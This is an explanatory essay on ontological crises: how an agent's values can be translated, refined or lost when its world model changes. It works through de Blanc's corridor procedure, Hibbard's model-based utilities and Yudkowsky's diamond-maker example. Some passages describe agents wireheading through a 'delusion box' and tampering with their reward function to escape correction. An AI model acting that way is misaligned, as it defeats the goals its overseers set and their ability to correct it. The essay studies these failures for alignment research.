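# Ontological crises and the difference between refining values and losing them

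## What an ontological crisis is

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent has defined its values in terms of one model of the world and then stops believing in that model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space, such as a room, at a particular temperature. In the agent's model, the movement of atoms determines temperature, so the goal is defined by how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no clear outlines. The new model may not include them at all. Although the room has not changed, the agent can no longer work out which states of the room it wants, and it cannot plan until it or someone else restates the goal in the new model's terms.

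People face the same problem. The entry on ontological crises at LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, describes a believer who loses faith in God. Motives that came from the believer's religious view of life may then seem obsolete or even meaningless, so the person has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new view. De Blanc wanted researchers to find out how people do this, since anyone building an agent to serve human values would want to know how humans reinterpret them.

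### Ontologies, utility functions and translations

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things, properties and states that an agent uses to model the world. A utility function gives each possible state or outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The classical agent's ontology contains atoms with positions and speeds, and its utility function might give 1 to every arrangement of atoms whose motion amounts to a temperature of 20 degrees and 0 to every other arrangement. A translation is any rule, however bad, that restates values defined in the old ontology in terms of the new one.

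A designer could avoid the problem by fixing the agent's ontology, but an agent that can never improve its model of the world is not very powerful. If the agent instead learns its ontology from scratch, programmers may not understand the resulting model, and they can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand. De Blanc therefore proposed that programmers write the utility function once, over a model they understand, and use a systematic procedure to translate it to other models. In practice, he expected the agent to divide its belief among many candidate ontologies. The procedure would translate the utility function to all of them before anyone switched the agent on.

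The basic formula is short. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U gives a number to each state in O₀. Let φ be a map that takes each state in O₁ to a state in O₀. Then U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then apply U", is a utility function on the new ontology:

U′(s) = U(φ(s)), for every new state s.

The map must run from new states to old ones because only the old states have scores. To score a state described in quantum terms, the agent finds the classical state it corresponds to and looks up that state's score.

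Often no single old state is the right counterpart, so de Blanc let φ return probabilities. The score of a new state is then an average of old scores, weighted by how strongly the new state corresponds to each old one:

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summing over all old states t.

If "20 degrees" scores 1 and "21 degrees" scores 0, a quantum state that corresponds to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1 scores 0.9.

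This gives the agent a well-defined utility function for any φ, including a bad one. If φ mapped every quantum state to "20 degrees", the formula would still work, but the agent would be satisfied even in a burning room. The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc searched for the map that makes the two models fit each other most closely, and he tried this method on a toy model of a corridor.

Some restatements of a goal are harmless. Writing a target temperature in Fahrenheit changes only the numbers. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes the form of a goal from its meaning, so two goals can be written differently and still mean the same thing. Some changes to the world model are harmless too. A driver heading for a new destination in a familiar town can plan with a rough mental map or a detailed one and take the same roads. An ontological crisis is harder than either case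 because the new model no longer contains the things that gave the old goal its meaning.

### Goals defined over sensory input

There is a way to avoid the crisis altogether, which is to define the goal over what the agent senses and leave the outside world out of it. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, set out as a mathematical definition of general intelligence. AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it acts and then receives an input with two parts, an ordinary observation and a reward, which is simply a number. Its utility from cycle k to the end of its life at cycle m is the sum

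r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m,

and it picks the actions with the highest expected sum. There are no atoms in that expression. AIXI can replace its beliefs about the environment as often as the evidence demands, and the goal stays as it was, because the reward arrives in the same form under every hypothesis. De Blanc granted this: the set of possible input sequences is one part of the agent's ontology that never changes.

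He still rejected this approach. Someone who builds an agent to regulate temperature wants a warm room, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may also try to manipulate the outside system that produces the signal.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) reviews an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device with which an agent can rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the box delivers a constant 1, and the agent would average some lower reward r without it. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. Choosing to use the box is worth at least P, and doing without it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so the agent prefers the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.9, this threshold is about 91 percent. The agent can raise P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. Hibbard notes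 that the arguments are not complete proofs.

An agent can also target the program that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds it can collect more reward by altering its reward function and escaping correction.

Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world. He illustrates the idea with his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he counts them as reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would distort his picture of how they are doing. An agent built this way has a similar reason to stay out of the delusion box. But its designer cannot know in advance what the learned model will look like, and so can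 only supply specifications (descriptions, pictures, measurements) for the agent to match against structures in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. This is the same problem de Blanc described, and it can arise as soon as the agent starts running.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from reward sums to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because AI alignment may require goals that a user can specify. These functions still score histories of actions and inputs. A designer who wants such an agent to keep a room at 20 degrees still has to translate that goal in advance, by deciding which histories count as the room being at 20 degrees under every model of physics the agent might come to hold.

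### Refining values and losing them

An agent that cares about the world will sometimes need to translate its values. The result may be value refinement, which makes the values more precise or better fitted to the facts while keeping what the agent cared about. It may also be value drift, which replaces what the agent cared about, whether or not anyone notices.

Other writers use "drift" more loosely. The Effective Altruism Forum's *value drift* entry applies the term to any change in the values of a person or community, including welcome changes that come with growing wiser. LessWrong's *value drift* page emphasizes changes that nobody originally intended. Neither usage distinguishes refining a value from losing it, since either can happen whether or not the change was intended.

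Selection-driven drift is a shift in the values found in a population because minds with some values are copied, survive or are deployed more than minds with others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve, so that some traits spread and others vanish. This drift can happen without any mind changing its values. Suppose a population has 500 cautious minds and 500 bold ones. If customers order three new copies of every bold mind and none of the cautious ones, the population goes from 50 to 80 percent bold.

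An outside observer may find it hard to tell whether a person has refined a value or drifted from it. Suppose two friends gave up meat ten years ago because they did not want animals killed for their food. One has thought the matter over and refined that value into the rule "eat no meat that required killing an animal". The other stopped thinking about animals long ago and has drifted. Meat now disgusts her, and her rule is "eat no animal flesh". Both have refused the same dishes for ten years, because all the meat on the menus they read came from killed animals. Cultivated meat, which producers grow from a small sample of cells and in principle without slaughter, is the first food that only the second rule forbids.

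Vegans and vegetarians disagree about whether they would eat cultivated meat. *Investigating the market for cultivated meat as pet food* (Oven, Yoxon and Milburn, 2022) analysed a 2019 survey of 729 cat and dog owners. They were recruited through social media and partly through vegan groups, so the figures describe that sample and not vegetarians in general. Of the 238 vegans and vegetarians, 39 would eat cultivated meat and 154 would not. Of those 154, 86 would still feed it to their pets. We can't tell from these answers alone who has kept a value and who has lost one. Someone might refuse because of a habit that has outlived its reason, a worry about health, or an objection to eating flesh that they held from the start. A person with that original objection would be drifting from their values if they agreed to eat cultivated meat.

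### Six candidate tests

The cases that follow try six ways of telling refinement from drift.

- Agreement on old cases: the new values give every situation that the old model covered the same score as before.
- Matching structure: the translation pairs up parts of the two models that behave alike, so that each model can stand in for the other when the agent makes predictions.
- Independence from the order of learning: the agent ends up with the same values whichever of two discoveries it makes first.
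- Freedom from factual error: the change does not depend on a false belief.
- Endorsement by the agent: the agent approves of the change, whether one asks it beforehand, afterwards or both.
- The cause of the change: the new values came about in the right way, for instance through evidence and reflection and not through tampering.

### Why digital minds make the question pressing

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so people can copy, pause, edit or merge it. Researchers who forecast such minds define them more narrowly. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) defines them by observable traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. He considers digital minds still largely hypothetical but projects that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, and he warns that individuals are hard to count when they can be cloned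 or forked. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) reserve the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate among the 67 experts they surveyed was a 20 percent chance of such a system by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050, though the sample probably leaned towards people who take the subject seriously. Questions about translation arise for any software mind that has values and a model of the world it can revise, even if it meets neither definition.

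Editing an agent's values is a more obvious risk than mistranslating them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that electronic interventions could reprogram a digital mind's goals directly. They add that people who change their own motives without foreseeing the drawbacks may become trapped, because the new motives may remove the wish to change back. A bad translation could trap an agent in the same way, since the agent will judge the translation by its mistranslated values and may find nothing wrong.

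Copying a digital mind makes mistakes about its values more dangerous, besides creating puzzles about what its concern for itself refers to. If a company makes a million copies of a digital mind just after it has mistranslated a value, all of them hold the same mistake, and their agreement with one another is no evidence that they are right. Exact copies also help an attacker, who can experiment on one until an attack works and then use it on the others. Where copies compete without regulation, Bostrom and Shulman expect whatever reproduces best in the very short run to override the values of existing governments and electorates. But copying also allows a check that humans don't have, because an earlier saved state of a digital mind could examine the effects of a later modification and approve or veto it.

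## A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested his translation procedure on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns there are five. Most people would say it should now go to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc wanted a procedure that reaches this answer from the two models alone, without anyone specifying which new square corresponds to which old one.

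### How the procedure compares two models

The procedure works on finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model enters a state, and the agent receives a sensory signal. The state depends on the action and the previous state, the signal depends only on the current state, and both can be partly random.

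Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, where x is a label and not a power. Each column stands for a state the agent might be in, and the numbers down the column are the probabilities of the possible next states. This is the matrix for "right" in the four-square corridor:

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
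| To 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The column "From 3" has its 1 in the row "To 4", because a step right from the third square leads to the fourth. The column "From 4" has its 1 in the same row, because the agent pushes against the end wall and stays where it is. The output matrix A also has one column per state, which gives the probability of each signal in that state. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the squares in between look the same to it. De Blanc kept the actions and signals the same in both models.

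De Blanc wanted φ, the map from new states to old ones, to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that their states pair off one to one with the same transitions and signals, φ should be such a pairing. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He considered this last case the relevant one because two models of the same reality should resemble it and therefore each other.

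He searched for the best φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite its name, φ⁻¹ need not undo φ exactly. Each model should be able to simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its current state into old terms with φ, apply the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix notation, read from right to left, this means φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also make similar predictions about what the agent will see, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

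De Blanc measured closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which says how badly one probability distribution, q, stands in for another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) ), summing over all outcomes i.

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of their columns, with the model's own column as p and the translated one as q. In the corridor every move has a certain outcome, so a column's divergence is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the translated prediction gave to what really happens. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability of one half costs 0.69. The search looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total:

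Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the two output terms. Those products are undefined because A₀ has three rows, one for each signal, and φ⁻¹ can only multiply a matrix with four rows, one for each old square. The output terms above follow the paper's prose instead.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total until no small change helps. This can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall, and his program found several of these. The best result of ten runs was this φ:

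| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the new middle square corresponds about equally to old squares 2 and 3. The original goal gives 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the others, so the translated scores, shown in the bottom row of the table, are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should stand at the right end, as intuition suggests.

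This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached it. The term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is zero only if the new right end corresponds entirely to the old right end and no other new square corresponds to the old right end at all. So the sensors alone are enough to give the right answer, however φ maps the squares in between.

The moves are harder to match. Walking from one end to the other takes three steps in the old model and four in the new one, so no φ can make every prediction correct. If an agent on new square 2 steps right, φ maps its starting position to old square 2, and the old model moves it to old square 3. The φ⁻¹ that de Blanc found sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability 0.283. The agent actually moves to new square 3, so the translated prediction has a log loss of −ln 0.283, or 1.26.

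### A goal in the middle of the corridor

De Blanc tried only one goal, but his φ can translate any other. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, an example that is not de Blanc's. The translated scores are then the third row of the table: 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0. Only one square had value in the old corridor, but in the new one the fourth square has full value and the third has about half.

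This changes what the agent does. It can only step left or right, so it cannot stand still in the middle of the corridor. In the old model, its best plan was to land on the third square every other step, for an average score of 0.5, and it didn't matter whether it stepped left or right in between. In the new model, its best plan is to pace between the third and fourth squares, for an average of about 0.75. Pacing between the fourth square and the right end would average only 0.5. The agent now has a preference between left and right that it lacked before.

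Whether this is a refinement or a loss depends on why the agent wanted the third square. If it wanted to be one step from the right end, only the fourth square of the new corridor should score. If it wanted to be two steps from the left end, only the third should. If it wanted to be two thirds of the way along, the ideal spot lies between the third and fourth squares and closer to the fourth, so the scores from φ are about right. All three descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, and neither T nor A records which one the agent had in mind.

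### What a round trip loses

De Blanc also checked how much information survives translation from the old model to the new one and back. The product φφ⁻¹ represents this round trip. If nothing were lost, it would be the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Its diagonal entries are 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1, so an agent that starts at either end is certain to return to the same square, while one that starts on a middle square has about a 15 percent chance of returning to a different one. One entry in the printed matrix must be a mistake. It gives old square 3 a probability of 0.137 of coming back as old square 1, which would make that column add up to more than 1. Multiplying the two matrices gives 0.001 for that entry.

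The same product shows how the round trip changes a goal. The right-end goal returns unchanged. The third-square goal, which was 0, 0, 1, 0, returns as 0, 0.134, 0.856, 0, so some of its value has moved to the second square. How much a translation loses therefore depends on which distinctions the goal relies on.

The product in the other order, φ⁻¹φ, takes a new square into the old model and back. De Blanc described both products as close to the identity, but that overstates the closeness here. The new middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and it is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable because the new model has five squares and the old one has only four. This second loss matters less for judging whether an agent has kept its values, because it concerns distinctions that were not in the old model, so the old goal cannot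 have depended on them.

### Two rooms that look alike

A perfect match can still reverse a goal, as in another example of a kind de Blanc did not consider. A nursing robot works in the dark in two rooms, A and B, which its sensors cannot tell apart. It can stay where it is or walk to the other room. A patient is in room A, and the robot's goal is to be there. The robot then replaces its model with one that also has two dark rooms, 1 and 2, and the same two actions. Room 1 is in fact the patient's room.

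If φ matches 1 with A and 2 with B, each model predicts the other perfectly, and the total divergence is zero. If φ matches 1 with B and 2 with A, the total is also zero, since walking still leads to the other room, staying still leads nowhere, and both rooms are still dark. But the robot stays with the patient under the first map and sits in the empty room under the second. Checking the round trip doesn't reveal the swap either, because swapping the rooms twice restores the original arrangement.

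De Blanc's requirements conflict in this case. Swapping the names of rooms 1 and 2 changes none of the matrices, so a rule that ignores names must treat the two rooms alike and match each of them half with A and half with B. That mapping is not an isomorphism, though de Blanc requires one when the models are isomorphic. It also gives both rooms a score of 0.5, so the robot no longer prefers either room. Hill climbing avoids this conflict only because it starts from random values, so chance decides whether the robot keeps its goal.

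A close match shows that the agent can use either model to predict the other, and that any difference it can detect with its sensors and actions has a counterpart in the new model. When only one map fits perfectly, each old state also has a single counterpart that plays the same part in the model. But when several maps fit equally well, a close match does not establish that the agent is still pursuing what it cared about. To settle the question for the robot, someone would need a fact that is in neither T nor A, for example that the robot is now standing beside the patient and that the new model places it in room 1.

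An agent may often have such facts. Colthurst (2013), in a critique of de Blanc's paper, argued that the agent should usually be given φ rather than have to construct it, because the evidence for a new theory tends to show how the new terms relate to the old ones. Special relativity, for example, set a limit on how fast things can move relative to one another and also described how to combine velocities under that limit. A robot that learned its new model by walking through the rooms, and kept track of where it was, could easily tell which room was which.

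### Matching structure in larger models

*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) works out the general form of the two-room problem for a system that translates between two collections of images without being told which images belong together. The system trains one network for each direction, so that translated images look like members of the target collection and a round trip returns the original image. The paper proves that if a collection has a symmetry, meaning a way of rearranging it that leaves all the probabilities unchanged, then combining that rearrangement with a perfect solution produces a different perfect solution. It also proves that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one symmetry. The dark rooms have one symmetry besides leaving everything alone, so they have two perfect maps. The corridor has no other symmetry, because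 its ends look different and its actions have a direction.

Neural networks do learn these unwanted solutions. When Moriakov and colleagues trained the system to translate a collection of handwritten digits into itself, the networks tended to permute the digits, for example by turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, instead of learning the obvious solution of leaving each digit alone.

Richer collections may have fewer symmetries, and their structure alone can be enough to match most items correctly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent a text's meaning. Lists from different models can't be compared directly. The researchers trained a translator without any pairs of embeddings from the same text. It had to produce embeddings that looked typical of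 the target model, preserve the relationships between texts, and return each embedding to its starting point after a round trip. In tests on batches of 8,192 texts, between 82 and 100 percent of the translations were closer to the correct embedding than to any other in the batch, depending on the pair of models. Without the round-trip requirement, the score for one pair of models fell from 91 percent to zero.

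The translator was less reliable on unfamiliar material. It had trained on questions and answers from Wikipedia, and some pairs of models scored only 1 percent on medical records. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best result from several starting points, much as de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. Jha's team could check translations against the original texts, but an agent translating its own values has no correct answer to check against.

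Symmetry is a problem even for simple maps. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a good match may mean nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method for finding out which algorithm a neural network is running. Researchers look for a map between the network's internal states and the steps of an algorithm, such that changing one has the same effect as changing the other. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they took language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and matched them perfectly to an algorithm for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. De Blanc's φ has much less freedom, since it is a single table of probabilities. But a designer who extended his method to a world model inside a neural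 network would have to limit how complicated φ could be. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

The choice of measure matters too. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares four ways of scoring how well a simpler causal model matches a detailed one. Two of them have the same form as de Blanc's two sums over actions but use a different measure of distance. A third compares the models' predictions only in the simpler model's terms, so a model with a single state, such as "somewhere in the corridor", gets a perfect score while carrying no information. De Blanc's total would penalise that model because it also requires the old model to predict the new one in detail.

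Sensible measures can favour different maps. In a simulated health study by Zennaro and colleagues, a detailed model put the probability of a car accident at 0.77 if a person smoked. The researchers then replaced part of it with a simpler model. The best map by the measure resembling de Blanc's gave 0.68, while the best map by the easier measure gave 0.34. On another task, where the two models had to classify patients in the same way, the second map did better. The researchers concluded that an agent should choose the measure to suit its purpose. An agent in an ontological crisis would have to choose while still unsure what its purpose meant.

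### Objections and limits

Colthurst had a larger objection, which applies even when φ is correct. Suppose an agent believes that it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to be as far along as possible, so it scores each position by its number. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, positions 30 to 39 all score 3, and the score jumps to 4 at position 40. The agent therefore has no reason to move from 30 to 39. A score that rose smoothly would fit its original goal better.

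A commenter on the critique pointed out that φ returns probabilities, so the translated scores can rise gradually. In de Blanc's corridor, if the four old squares score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new ones score 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4. But the gradual rise depends on which φ the search finds, and the total has no term that favors smooth scores.

Colthurst proposed choosing among all the utility functions that give the old score when averaged over the new positions within each old position. The choice would depend on the agent's "meta-preferences", its preferences about what its utility function should be like. The agent might favour smooth functions, simple ones, or ones that respect the symmetries of the new model. If an agent is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers a second, its old utility function does not settle how cautious it should be with the new one. Colthurst thought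 that designers would have to supply the meta-preferences.

De Blanc's formula would give an answer even there. Every column of φ adds up to 1, so each new state has to count as a mixture of old states, however little it resembles them. Under Hibbard's proposal, by contrast, an agent that finds nothing in its model to match its goal fails or keeps searching, which at least gives its designers a chance to notice the problem. A high remaining divergence could serve as a similar warning, but de Blanc did not specify a threshold.

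He called the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. He left others to deal with agents whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. He also questioned his starting point, which separates uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. An alternative would be to give the agent a single model, assign utilities to only some of the model's states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. Eight years later, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, still described translation between mismatched models as a problem and noted that the models may seriously contradict each other.

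De Blanc also left open how to find maps between larger models with internal structure. In the corridor, each state is a single square and the goal is a score for each square. Most goals concern things a state contains, such as diamonds, and any sizeable model has far too many states to score one at a time.

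## A diamond maker that learns nuclear physics

An agent can stop caring about what its programmers intended even if it keeps its original concepts and its goal stays exactly as they wrote it. A cautious designer might choose this approach because translating a value can go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described such an agent in *Ontology identification problem*, an article for Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. The agent is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, but it ends up indifferent to every diamond on Earth.

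### Counting carbon atoms

Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond in the world is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Nobody can define happiness or fairness so neatly, so a goal about diamond lets researchers study a change of ontology without also working out what people value. To keep the example simple, he assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and never meets another agent like itself.

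AIXI would be the natural starting point, but its goal concerns only its own inputs. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict those inputs, and there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds inside an arbitrary program. One program might predict well by simulating a civilization whose members work out what AIXI will see next. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to decode those members' thoughts, which would work only if they had already counted the diamonds.

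Yudkowsky therefore limited the hypotheses. His agent, which he called AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of indivisible atoms that obey roughly the physics of 1900. It describes all of these universes in the same format, giving each atom a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent can apply this function to any future it considers because it describes every such future in this format.

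The example needs two more assumptions. The simulated atoms must reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far, which the real physics of 1900 could not do. The agent must also know where it is in each universe and how to predict its webcam's data from the simulated light hitting the webcam.

The agent then works much as AIXI does. It gives each atomic universe a probability and updates these probabilities as webcam data arrives. For every available action, it calculates how much diamond each universe would end up containing, averages these amounts weighted by probability, and takes the action with the highest average. As long as the evidence fits classical atoms, this should produce diamonds.

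### What the agent concludes from nuclear evidence

Suppose the webcam now shows a radiation detector clicking beside a piece of radium. The clicks come from atoms breaking apart, and none of the agent's universes contains atoms that can break. A physicist would give up the belief in indivisible atoms, but AIXI-atomic can't, because evidence can only move probability among the hypotheses an agent already has.

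Hypotheses in which the laboratory is just a collection of indivisible atoms predict the wrong clicks, so they become improbable. But the agent's hypotheses also include a universe where an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. This hypothesis predicts the clicks correctly. It is absurdly complicated, but Yudkowsky expected it to be the simplest one left that fits the facts, so the agent comes to believe it.

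The agent can now predict nuclear experiments as well as a physicist can, but it believes that the radium and all the diamonds on Earth are patterns in the giant computer's memory. Since a pattern in memory is not a type-6 atom, the agent believes the only type-6 atoms are in the imagined world outside the simulation, where the computer stands. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to make diamonds in that outside world. Yudkowsky thought it was not obvious what this would lead it to do. It might try to send signals to whoever built the computer, but it would have no reason to turn a real lump of coal into diamond.

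### Caring only about fundamental carbon

Yudkowsky argued that AIXI-atomic behaves exactly like an agent that believes in nuclear physics but cares only about worlds with fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms that have no parts. The reason lies in how both agents score an action *a*:

V(a) = Σ P(h) · U(h, a), summing over all hypotheses h.

An action's score is a sum over worlds with fundamental carbon and worlds without it. AIXI-atomic gives every world without it a probability of zero, so those worlds add nothing to the score. They also add nothing for an agent that gives them a total probability of 99.9999 percent, if its utility function always returns zero there because they contain no type-6 atoms. If the two agents agree on the relative probabilities of the remaining worlds, they rank all actions the same way. This would still be true if the utility function returned some other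 constant for the worlds without fundamental carbon, since that would add the same amount to every action's score.

The second agent could be almost certain that pressing a button would turn a mountain into diamond and still assign no value to pressing it. It would prefer an action that added a single atom of diamond in a world it thought had a one-in-a-million chance of being real.

Nobody has changed AIXI-atomic's utility function, and it scores every old case as before, so it is hard to say what the agent has lost. The programmers meant the hard, clear material in rings and drill bits, though one could insist that the agent wanted fundamental carbon all along and has been faithful to its goal. Until the nuclear evidence arrived, the programmers had no reason to distinguish that material from "diamond made of fundamental carbon", because they believed it was made of fundamental carbon.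 Now that the two no longer describe the same thing, keeping the original wording amounts to choosing the second description, which nothing in our universe fits.

Yudkowsky saw a similar problem in people who despair on learning that everything is made of atoms and wonder how that leaves room for love. Human desires evolved to respond to the way the brain ordinarily represents other people. Picturing someone as a cloud of atoms does not trigger those desires, so a person may conclude that nothing made of atoms can matter, even though the people they have loved were always made of atoms.

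### Rebinding "carbon"

The sensible response to the nuclear evidence is to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to count those instead. Yudkowsky called this rebinding. The agent attaches the term "carbon" in its utility function to carbon's counterpart in the new ontology. In de Blanc's notation, the map φ takes a nuclear description of the world and removes everything the old model did not contain, leaving only types of atom and their bonds. The old utility function can then score the result.

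Arbital's article describes rebinding as an open problem that lacks even a candidate formula. De Blanc's earlier procedure is arguably a candidate for small models, but it matches whole states of the world and cannot pick out objects such as atoms.

The article suggests several ways for an agent to find carbon again. The agent could search its new model for something that fits a description, such as having six each of three kinds of particle and being bound to four similar things. But the programmers would have to guess much of the structure in advance. The agent could instead look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The tutorial version of the article, LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, notes that the cause might be the stone, the light bouncing off it, the geological pressure that formed it or the laws of physics. Narrowing this down would take several sets of labelled examples.

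A third approach starts from how people think. An engineer thinks about an airplane's wings when working on lift and its atoms when working on corrosion, and knows that both describe the same airplane. An agent that models the world in layers like this could attach its goal to the upper layer. It would care about "that sparkly hard stuff", whatever it turned out to be made of, and discoveries about nuclei would change only the lower layer. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had a mathematical theory of how to update such a model, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

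The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) says that writers on this subject usually pick examples in which it is fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis. Identifying carbon by its six protons looks like an obvious resolution, though less so once the agent learns about neutrons.

### Does carbon-14 count?

Most carbon atoms are carbon-12, with six protons and six neutrons. A carbon-14 atom has eight neutrons, which makes it about a sixth heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The old utility function doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is worth as much as any other, because the old model contained no neutrons.

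The second most common form of carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about 1 percent of natural carbon, though LessWrong's tutorial says it is carbon-14. The difference matters here because every natural diamond contains some carbon-13. Suppose the agent rebinds "carbon" to "six protons and six neutrons". An atom in a diamond will then count only if it and all four of its neighbours are carbon-12, which is true of about 95 percent of the atoms in a natural stone. Under this translation, the agent would assign a lower value to every diamond the programmers had ever seen, and it would have a new reason to filter out carbon-13.

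Requiring agreement on old cases therefore rules out "six protons and six neutrons", but both "six protons" and "six protons and at most seven neutrons" remain possible. Half of any sample of carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, and natural diamonds are so old that practically none of it is left in them. The two remaining rules give natural diamonds the same score and disagree only about diamonds that someone makes from carbon-14.

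More facts might help the agent decide whether to count carbon-14. If it wants diamonds that will last a million years, radioactive decay is a good reason to leave carbon-14 out. If it counts only the diamonds that will exist next year, decay hardly matters, but it still has to decide whether the extra weight matters. Chemists in 1900 distinguished carbon from other elements by both its bonding and its weight, and they had never needed to say which mattered more.

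### Chimpanzees and the concept of a person

The question about carbon-14 sounds trivial because people don't care about it. Yudkowsky compared it with one they do care about, whether a chimpanzee is a person. He was asking whether we should care a great deal about chimpanzees, the way we care about people, and not how to define the word "person".

Someone who has met only humans and rocks can easily apply the concept of a person. Suppose they then learn that minds depend on brains, and that different brain regions support different abilities. Chimpanzees have many of the same regions as humans, but a smaller frontal cortex. Yudkowsky described them as capable of empathy and planning, but not of recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Even if everyone agreed on these facts, they would still have to decide how much that combination of abilities matters.

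Any precise restatement of "person" in terms of brains determines whether chimpanzees count as persons, even if whoever wrote it has never heard of chimpanzees. A definition that requires recursive language excludes them, while one that requires only empathy and planning includes them. This is why Yudkowsky held that rebinding involves value judgements. An agent that updates its concepts may be settling how it will treat beings it has not yet encountered, even though the update looks purely technical.

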